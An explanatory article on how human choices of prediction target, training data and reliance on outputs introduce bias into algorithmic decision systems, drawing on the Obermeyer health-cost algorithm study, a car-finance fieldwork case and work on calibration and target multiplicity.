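# How human biases enter AI systems through problem framing, data selection and user trust

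## What bias means and the three points where people bring it in

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help people decide who sees a doctor first, who gets a loan and who gets a job interview. The people who build and use these systems can bring their own biases into the systems or into the decisions they make with them. Researchers in computer science, statistics, psychology and medicine study how this happens, and much of their work concerns three human choices. Someone decides what the system should predict (problem framing), someone chooses the records used to build it or takes whatever is available (data selection), and someone acts on the output, whether or not it is trustworthy (reliance).

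Each of the three can go wrong on its own. Suppose a clinic wants a triage tool, a program that ranks arriving patients by how urgently they need a doctor. It has no records of urgency, so the team builds the tool to predict which patients will be admitted to hospital. Parents with small children at home often decline admission, so the tool ranks sick parents too low. More records would not help, because they would still measure admission rather than urgency. Now suppose the team had chosen a sound target but used only weekday, daytime records. Night-shift workers hardly appear in them, so the tool's rankings of these workers are inaccurate. Or suppose the target and records are both sound and the tool is right about nineteen patients in twenty, but the nurse at the desk has stopped checking its rankings. When the tool wrongly gives a grey, sweating patient a low ranking, the nurse tells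 him to take a seat.

### Three meanings of one word

In statistics, bias is error that tends in one direction, so it does not cancel out over many measurements as random error does. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with a person's height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, ĥ = h + ε. If the errors from a ruler average zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. Toma and colleagues, in a study the paper cites, found that men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, but that men do so more often and by more. Averaging more profiles will not remove this error, and the measured height gap between the sexes will be too large.

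In everyday speech, bias means prejudice or unfair treatment, which can occur without any measurement error. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to virtual classes by surname in 2020. The boards were slow to hire teachers, and classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the children whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. In US census data from 2000, Stinson found that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Sorting by surname does no harm at a conference registration desk, because everyone still gets a badge.

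Psychologists use "bias" in a third sense, to mean the predictable mistakes that come from mental shortcuts. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) starts from the shortcuts that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability). They judge whether a case belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a stereotype (representativeness), and they adjust too little from the first number or opinion they encounter (anchoring).

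Bias here means systematic error or unequal treatment that runs in one direction, whatever its origin. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a system's accuracy, scores or outcomes. It may or may not be evidence of bias.

### How a model takes over a bias

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, explain training with a lender that holds data on 1,000 people. Each person is one example, which has inputs such as income and occupation, and a label. The label is the recorded answer that the model should reproduce, in this case whether the person repaid a past loan. The team trains on 600 examples, uses 100 to choose between versions of the model, and keeps 300 back as a test set to check the final model. During training, a program scores each borrower, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers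 to shrink that distance. The distance is the quantity to optimise, and a common choice is the mean squared error, (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², where yᵢ is borrower i's label (1 for repaid, 0 for not) and f(xᵢ) is the model's score.

That formula uses repayment as a proxy for creditworthiness. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a team uses in place of the one it cares about, as others have used cost in place of illness. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, which scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and so to more "reoffended" labels.

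Prejudice becomes a statistical error when a model learns from prejudiced judgments. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on managers' ratings of past applicants, and the managers rated women a little below their merit. In the notation used for height, each rating equals merit plus an error, and for women the error averages less than zero. A model that reproduces the ratings perfectly has no error by the measure its builders use, but it underrates new female applicants just as the managers did. Testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the same managers rated the people in the test set.

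Mental shortcuts more often affect which data developers choose. Vakali and Tantalaki link two of these shortcuts, availability and representativeness, to developers using the dataset that is easiest to get and assuming that it resembles the world. In their example, developers trained face recognition systems on photographs from rich countries, and the systems were less accurate for people with dark skin. They drew these links from published surveys and cases, which show that the explanation is plausible but not how often it applies.

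### Calibration and error rates

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the condition occurs. For example, about 80% of the people who score 80% turn out to have the condition. The score is calibrated across groups if this holds within each group. Suppose the triage tool gives every patient a score of either 80% or 20% for serious illness, and the clinic treats patients who score 80% as urgent. The numbers below are invented, and each group has 100 patients.

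| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who score 80% (of whom ill) | 50 (40) | 20 (16) |
| Patients who score 20% (of whom ill) | 50 (10) | 80 (16) |
| Ill patients in total | 50 | 32 |
| Ill patients the tool misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Well patients it marks urgent | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the tool misses half the ill patients in group B and a fifth of them in group A. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this gap reflects a general limit. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have the same share of ill people or prediction is perfect: calibration in each group, equal average scores among the ill of both groups, and equal average scores among the well.

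Let y be the average score of the ill and x that of the well, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of ill people, so a group in which a share μ is ill must satisfy μ = yμ + x(1 − μ). This gives μ = x / (1 − y + x). Since x and y are the same in both groups, μ must be too. The formula fails only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means every score is right.

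The theorem explains a long dispute over COMPAS. Critics showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to have a high-risk score, and defenders showed that the scores were calibrated for both groups. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, each side had measured a different thing. The theorem also means that unequal error rates alone do not prove that someone introduced bias, since unequal rates of illness or arrest will produce them too. Calibration does not rule out bias either, because a score can closely match a flawed label.

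### The three stages, and two other schemes

Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm, and most of them fall readily into framing, data selection or use.

Problem framing includes three kinds of bias. Measurement bias comes from a proxy that fits the real target badly, or fits it worse for some groups. Learning bias comes from an objective that improves overall performance but worsens performance on rare cases. For instance, when engineers shrink a model to save memory, it keeps the frequent patterns and loses the infrequent ones. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. Vakali and Tantalaki mention diabetes models that rely on HbA1c, a blood measure whose levels vary across ethnic groups.

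Three more kinds of bias come from data selection. Representation bias means too few examples of some people or places. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and models trained on it do worse on pictures of bridegrooms from India or Pakistan. Historical bias arises even from an accurate sample if the world it records was unequal. For example, software that builds word associations from news text links "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men. Evaluation bias arises when the test data includes too few people from some groups to reveal failures on them. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard sets of face images. A program that failed on half of the dark-skinned women in the second set would have lost only about two percentage points of accuracy, and few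 developers would have looked for the cause.

Deployment bias is the only type that enters when a system is used. It arises when people use the system for something other than the problem it was built to solve, as when courts use a forecast of future crime to help set the length of a sentence.

Suresh and Guttag warn that their categories overlap, and the categories do not fit these three points perfectly. Measurement bias, for example, covers both the choice of arrest as the label, which is a framing decision, and uneven policing, which is a fault in how the records were produced. Learning and aggregation bias are engineering choices that could have their own stage. They come under framing here because they also determine what the model optimises, and for whom.

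The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the process differently. Its draft report, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), divides the life of a system into pre-design, design and development, and deployment. Pre-design covers both framing the problem and finding data. This grouping helps a manager who wants to know which team to ask, but it is less useful for finding a cause, because a bad label and a missing population need different repairs. The final version, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), adds testing as a fourth stage that runs throughout and sorts biases by origin into systemic (the habits of institutions), statistical and human. NIST described the main change from the draft as a new emphasis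 on bias outside the algorithms and their training data.

### What trust changes

Suresh and Guttag write the final decision as d = h(f(x), z). Here f(x) is the model's output for a case x, z is everything else the decision-maker knows, and h is how a person or institution uses the two to decide. The nurse who stops looking at patients has changed h by giving z no weight. An audit of f alone would miss this change because the model is still the same.

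Users' trust affects the model itself only when their choices or ratings return as training data. If the clinic retrains its tool every year on the nurse's decisions, the grey-faced man enters the training data as a patient who could wait. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs change the data or the people that later versions learn from. Suresh and Guttag describe one among factory workers. Inspectors find more errors at a site they watch more closely, and the higher count then justifies closer watching.

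Reliance on an automated system can be well placed, but automation bias is a faulty form of it, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who called the bias "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice.

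The strength of automation bias depends heavily on who takes part in the study. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, paid by the task, on questions in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did tasks from their own work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Experts may still miss errors when they are tired and have a backlog. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues warn that placing a human overseer beside a system gives little protection without procedures and a workplace culture to support it.

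### Changing one stage at a time

Suresh and Guttag also give a simple example of how to tell the stages apart. In their imagined hospital, a researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and it improves. A colleague finds that a hiring model scores women too low and adds many more women's résumés, but the model does not improve. The disparities looked similar, but the heart model had too few examples of women, while the hiring model had plenty of examples with bad labels. Adding résumés rated by the same source only added more of the same error.

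A one-stage comparison changes the framing, the data or the use, holds the other two fixed, and measures how far the disparity moves. To test framing, a team keeps the same people and inputs and changes the label. To test data, it keeps the label and changes the records. To test use, it gives people the same cases and varies only the advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, varied the advice in this way, though it counted errors overall and did not compare groups of patients. Participants wrote prescriptions with correct computer alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. Since only the advice differed, the change came from the advice and how participants responded to it.

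Such a comparison measures the effect of one stage while the other two stay as they are. The colleague's extra résumés made no difference while the ratings were skewed, but they might have helped if the ratings had been fair, so finding no effect from changing the data does not prove that the data were sound. Dividing a disparity among the three stages therefore requires further assumptions about the order in which they are fixed.

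## A US health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Outsiders can seldom run a one-stage comparison on a commercial system, because companies rarely disclose its training data or objective. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a score that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. They had access to the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later health, and they traced a racial disparity to the choice of label.

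The score belongs to a class of tools that, by industry estimates, rank about 200 million people in the United States each year. Hospitals and insurers use them to fill places on care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who would gain most. Medical records don't show that gain, because it depends on how the same patient would have fared without the programme. Hospitals therefore assume that the sickest patients gain most, and developers build tools to find them.

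### From insurance claims to a place on the programme

The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. All were insured, 71.2% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for older people.

For each patient, the software took in a year of insurance claims data: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The manufacturer had left out race. The software was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their own doctors, who saw further information from the records and considered whether the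 programme would help.

Cost was a defensible label because the programme existed partly to save money, and sicker patients cost more on average. Insurers also have exact figures for spending, whereas no single number measures a person's health. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about health

Obermeyer and colleagues checked calibration across race by comparing average spending and the average number of active chronic conditions between Black and white patients with the same score.

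| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost but poorly calibrated for illness. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients.

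Both results can be true because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144.

A hypothetical example shows how this shifts the ranking. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly costs, but Black patients cost $1,800 less than white patients with the same conditions. A white patient with four conditions then costs $8,000, while a Black patient with four costs $6,200 and would need 4.9 conditions to reach $8,000. Even a model that predicted every bill perfectly would give the same score to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with nearly five, so greater accuracy would not remove the bias.

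A check that only compared Black patients' share of places with their share of the sample would have missed the shortfall. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so they would have seemed over-represented. Their average score was also slightly higher than that of white patients. But they were much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20 for white patients, and the shortfall appears only when the comparison accounts for illness.

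To express the shortfall in places, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working tool would fall short of 46.5%, because the swaps used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which no score could include in advance.

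The study does not establish why spending on Black patients was lower. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests late or interrupted care. Poor patients may miss care even when insured because they lack transport, child care or time off work. Distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices may also contribute. In a trial that the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care that doctors recommended. Barriers to access and doctors' prejudices can both reduce spending, and a model trained on spending does not distinguish between them.

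### Three labels, one dataset

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method, the same kinds of input (again excluding race) and a random two-thirds of the data. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients in the remaining third of the data whom each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

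| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients in the high-risk group nearly doubled between the first model and the last, rising by 12.6 percentage points. The models used the same data and differed only in their label, so the rise measures the effect of framing. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute it to label choice bias, the difference between the best possible prediction of what people care about and the prediction of a model trained on the label they have. Because nobody can observe the best possible prediction, the researchers tested for the bias by checking whether two labels put the same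 share of Black patients into high-risk groups of similar size.

The table also weakens the defence that cost was the right target because the programme was supposed to save money. Even an insurer interested only in savings had a reason to change the label. Care management raises spending on primary care and help at home, and saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. The model trained on avoidable cost identified more of this preventable spending than the model trained on total cost, and about 50% more Black patients. The health model captured only half a percentage point less of the avoidable costs than the total-cost model.

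None of the three labels measures who would benefit from the programme, so the experiment cannot identify the correct share of Black patients. But it shows that three defensible labels led to very different groups of patients.

After this work, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same sample, inputs and training process, but replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement on a measure of health was likely because the new label included health, but the size of the reduction is still informative because only the label changed. The test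 measured illness at a given score. It did not examine who enrolled or whether their health improved.

### Whether diagnoses measure illness or access to care

A count of diagnoses is an imperfect proxy for illness, because people who don't see a doctor don't get diagnosed. Black patients in this sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the counts may have missed more of their illnesses. If so, the true gap in illness would be wider than the recorded one, which was 4.8 conditions for Black patients against 3.8 for white patients. Diagnosis rates would undermine the finding only if Black patients were more likely to be diagnosed than equally sick white patients. That could conceivably happen through their more frequent emergency visits (0.35 a year against 0.19).

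Physical measurements provide a check that does not depend on which diagnosis a doctor entered. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol than white patients, more severe anaemia and poorer results on creatinine, a blood test of kidney function. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, the blood measure used in diabetes care, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that a blood pressure gap of this size implies a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

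The HbA1c and creatinine results need some caution because typical levels of both differ between ethnic groups for reasons that may have little to do with severity. The blood pressure gap is easier to interpret, and all five measures differ in the same direction, so the disparity is unlikely to have come from diagnostic habits alone.

However, patients who stay away from clinics have no diagnoses or blood tests on record. This is a bigger problem for the fix than for the original finding. A model trained on recorded conditions instead of costs will reproduce any under-diagnosis in the records, so it may still rank some Black patients too low.

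### What doctors' discretion added

Doctors made the enrolment decision for many of the patients, so they could have picked out those the score had ranked too low. The researchers compared the people who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black patients enrolled | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
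| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random draw represents race-blind enrolment by score. The Black share of actual enrolment was 0.9 percentage points higher, a difference of about a dozen of roughly 1,300 enrolments. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their own test gave a P value of 0.83, so chance could easily have produced a difference this small even if doctors corrected none of it.

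The third row gives the result of keeping the commercial score but choosing the patients with the highest predicted illness at each score level. This would have brought the Black share to 26.9%, most of the way to the share that ranking everyone by illness would have produced. So a person who considered patients' health as well as the score could have corrected much of the disparity, at least with a good prediction of health.

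It is harder to tell why this did not happen. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether insurance cover had been continuous. The simulations leave out many such factors. Some evidently mattered, because enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs, while patients drawn at random with the same scores would have accounted for 4.4%. The 0.9-point difference therefore reflects the whole enrolment process, of which doctors' judgment was one part.

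The hospital also had no comparison group of doctors who worked without the score, so the figures cannot show whether doctors trusted it too much, had too little time to question it or would have chosen the same patients without it. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that varied the advice, like those researchers have run with diagnostic AI.

### How the companies responded

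The paper did not name the product, but news reports identified it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

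According to GovTech, UnitedHealth responded that the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but the researchers had criticized the use of predicted cost as a measure of illness. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of harms involving AI, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" although Optum's own analysis had produced the same results. Obermeyer nevertheless worked with the company, without pay, on a better label. The 84% reduction came from that joint testing, and the paper describes a release to customers only as a goal.

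Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, tested two of its diagnosis-based risk models for Medicare patients and found no sign of racial bias under the definition from the Obermeyer study. This suggests that the problem does not affect every risk score, but the company that sells the models did the testing. Milliman also used Medicare claims, which do not contain blood results, so it could not check for under-diagnosis as the Obermeyer team had done.

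### US rules on clinical algorithms

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In a 2024 rule, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI (Federal Register, 2024). The rule's explanatory text cites the Obermeyer study. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use.

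Checking a tool's inputs for race works well when the tool adjusts its results by race. One equation for kidney function included an adjustment that meant Black patients had to have more advanced kidney failure before they could receive the same care. A hospital can find the race term and switch to a version without it. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools.

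The cost score never used race, so removing race would not have fixed it. The fault lay in the label the score was trained to predict, not in its inputs. A hospital searching under the 2024 rule would still find such a score, but only because it uses age and sex, and neither would alert anyone to the gap in spending. HHS did not require hospitals to find every tool that measures race indirectly, but it maintained that the general ban covers discrimination by proxy, and it listed published studies among the ways a hospital might learn of a risk. The cost score supports an argument made by the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group. Its *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* argues that the duty to identify and mitigate should extend to all tools, since bias can arise whatever the inputs are.

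Hospitals had to comply with these duties by 1 May 2025. According to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online guidance had by then made it unclear how the department would enforce them. In June 2026, HHS (2026) announced that a federal court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions and that its core protections remained in effect.

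A larger change concerned Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars race discrimination in federally funded programmes. According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, HHS's Title VI regulations had covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. The Justice Department dropped liability for effects alone from its own regulations in December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). HHS did the same in July 2026, though it will still consider statistical disparities as part of the evidence on whether someone discriminated intentionally.

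That distinction matters for label choice bias because the manufacturer excluded race and chose cost for ordinary commercial reasons, so an investigator would find a large effect and little sign of intent. Section 1557 remains law, but it takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. According to a commentary from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, Section 1557 is among the laws that adopted a test based on effects. HHS has now abandoned that test under Title VI, so it is uncertain how far the 2024 rule still covers a harmful proxy that nobody chose in order to discriminate.

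Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that looser federal certification of health software saves developers money and forces hospitals to do their own vetting. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, offers hospital leaders a checklist for auditing tools before purchase and sample clauses for vendor contracts. An audit of a score like Impact Pro would need to compare patients' scores with their illnesses, because a comparison with their costs would have shown almost nothing wrong.

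## How a car-finance team settled what to predict

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effects of a manufacturer's decision to use cost as its label, but they did not observe the decision being made. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a team that was still deciding what to predict. The paper uses invented names for the companies. DataVector is a large US e-commerce and media group, and CarCorp is its subsidiary. CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have low credit scores (between 300 and 600) or short credit histories. It sells these details, known as leads, to dealers who can arrange finance.

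One of the two authors worked as a data scientist in DataVector's core team from June to November 2017. The author led two other projects there, took part in many more, did over 50 interviews and wrote more than 400 pages of notes. The pair chose to report the CarCorp project because the work of defining the problem was especially easy to see there.

### From better leads to a score above 500

A project manager at CarCorp asked for data science to "improve the quality" of the leads it sold to dealers, because dealers who received poor leads might stop buying them. Colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some tied it to a person's salary, and others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They did agree that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to how likely the person was to get finance.

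Dealers had different approval rules, so a person whom one dealer refused might get a loan through another. The team therefore planned to predict each dealer's decision and match every lead with the dealer most likely to approve it. But although CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, few dealers told it whom they had approved, and dealers had little to gain from doing so. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting these decisions. In the meantime, the data scientists and the company looked for a target in the data they already had.

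The team settled on credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. US law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, and people had no reason to consent, since CarCorp did not lend. But for about 10% of leads, CarCorp had a score range from a business partner or a data seller, and these ranges improved its predictions of who would get finance. The team now planned to predict the range for the other 90%.

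The ranges did not line up, because one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested predicting only whether a person's score was above 500, since market research and industry word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The team could then put ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450 together in the lower class. But the range 476–525 included scores on both sides of 500, and it contained a lot of people. The models did little better than chance.

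Free tax statistics by postcode did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not tell whether it would be useful without paying for it first, and decided against it. About two months later the company halted the project.

By then the team had changed its target from the quality of a lead to the chance of getting finance, then to a dealer's decision, then to a credit score, and finally to which side of a cut-off the score fell on. The staff's idea of the goal had changed too. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another rather than the difficulty of defining a good lead.

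### A fairness decision that nobody discussed

Under the matching plan, the tool could have sent the details of an applicant with steady wages and a credit score of 480 to a dealer who had financed similar people. Under the cut-off, it would have sent them to nobody, even if some dealers had approved people with such scores. The change therefore determined whether people with scores below 500 would have any chance of getting finance through CarCorp. The team switched to the cut-off because approval data were scarce and two classes were easier to handle than many. Passi and Barocas report that the team's members never explicitly debated the ethical implications.

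Matching was not obviously the fairer plan. A matching tool learns from dealers' past approvals, so if a dealer had turned away good applicants from one neighbourhood, the tool would stop sending that dealer people who lived there. A cut-off would not depend on dealers' past decisions, so it might send them customers they had overlooked. Reasonable people could have argued for either plan, depending on whether they cared more about giving each applicant the best chance of a loan or about weakening dealers' existing biases. The company stopped the project, so these consequences remain hypothetical, and the paper does not measure a disparity between groups.

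Fieldwork in a single company can show how a target changed, step by step, and the reasons people gave, whereas a finished specification would have recorded only the cut-off of 500. How often this happens remains unknown, because the authors studied one company and, although they saw similar dynamics in its other projects, picked this one because it showed them well. The interviews they quote with business staff date from November 2017, about three months after the project stopped, so hindsight may have coloured the account of its early stages. The study also had no comparison team that discussed fairness, so it can't show whether such a discussion would have changed the target.

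### Counting the people a target affects

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, developed a way to count the people whose outcome depends on the target, for cases where several targets are defensible and places are limited. They train one model for each target and put the predictions on a common scale. A person x then receives a weighted mix of them:

s(x) = α₁ŷ₁(x) + α₂ŷ₂(x) + … + α_K ŷ_K(x)

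Here ŷₖ(x) is the prediction for target k, and the weights α are never negative and add up to 1. The κ people with the highest scores get the places. A person is "flippable" if some choices of weights put them among the top κ and others don't. Multi-target ambiguity is the share of people who are flippable.

Some agencies already combine targets this way. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which ranks homeless people for housing services, adds up predictions of three events: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits.

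Suppose a care programme has two places for five candidates. One model predicts injuries and another predicts heart disease. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Injury score | Heart disease score | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha, 24 | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Ben, 46 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Carla, 78 | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| Dev, 51 | 64 | 60 | 62 |
| Eli, 35 | 40 | 30 | 35 |

The injury score alone selects Asha and Ben, the heart disease score alone selects Carla and Ben, and the equal mix selects Ben and Dev. Dev gets a place whenever the injury score has between about 41% and 60% of the weight. Because Ben always gets a place and Eli never does, the other three of the five candidates are flippable, and the ambiguity is 60%. The equal mix also doubles the number of middle-aged people selected. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found the same effect in a partly artificial dataset in which they had concentrated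 a protected group in middle age.

They then applied the method to the public, partly synthetic version of the hospital data from the Obermeyer study, which has three targets: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. Nearly 5% of patients were flippable. When the researchers instead kept a single target and varied only the model, allowing any that was almost as accurate as the best, between 1% and slightly over 2% of patients were flippable, depending on the target. The choice of target therefore made more patients flippable than the choice among good models did.

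As in the original study, changing the target shifted the Black share of the top 3% of patients by more than ten percentage points. The mix that gave Black patients the most places put 95% of the weight on chronic conditions and 5% on total cost, which is close to predicting illness alone. When the researchers selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every mix.

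The number of people whose result changes with the choice of target measures arbitrariness only if all the targets are defensible. The evidence that cost understates Black patients' needs suggests that a poor target misclassified some of the 5%.

*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the same point with an interactive hiring simulator. The user sets sliders for how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and self-restraint matter in a good employee, then repeats this with different settings. For each setting, the program ranks real people's cognitive test results, draws 100 "good" employees at random from the top 15%, and trains a model to find similar people. It then compares the sex, age, education and nationality of the people each model selects. Gala and colleagues report that the differences are often large. However, some of the difference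 may come from the random draw, and the user invents the targets, so the simulator is not evidence about how employers choose. The designers left testing its effect on users to future work.

### How other teams choose

CarCorp's reasons for changing its target also appear in other fields. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about targets they had chosen. The interviewees weighed whether a target measured the right thing against how well they could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost and whether it would work at other sites. They often compromised on measuring the right thing, but several set firm minimums for accuracy. One required at least 0.7 on a common measure of the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5.

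Another interviewee, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. The model's inputs included kidney markers closely related to the definition of the new target, so its success may have meant little. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter with a model for a clinic. A data scientist who had combined several measures of student engagement went back to a single one because colleagues in engineering and product management distrusted the combined measure when it contradicted their beliefs about new features.

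Not every team chose the convenient option. One had an accurate model for flagging coeliac disease, but a member noticed that its training data covered only patients whom doctors had already thought ill enough to test. The clinic wanted to use the model on everyone, and the team dropped the project when it could not solve the problem. These accounts come from data scientists recruited through the researchers' professional networks, who were mostly recalling past work. They show that CarCorp was not an isolated case, but not how common such cases are.

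Training in machine learning does not seem to make the problem easy. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) gave 37 students with such training a lecture on how design choices cause harm, then asked them to analyse an application. In the group working on organ transplants, some students described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would. A model that predicts who would receive an organ learns to reproduce hospitals' past decisions, including any unfair ones.

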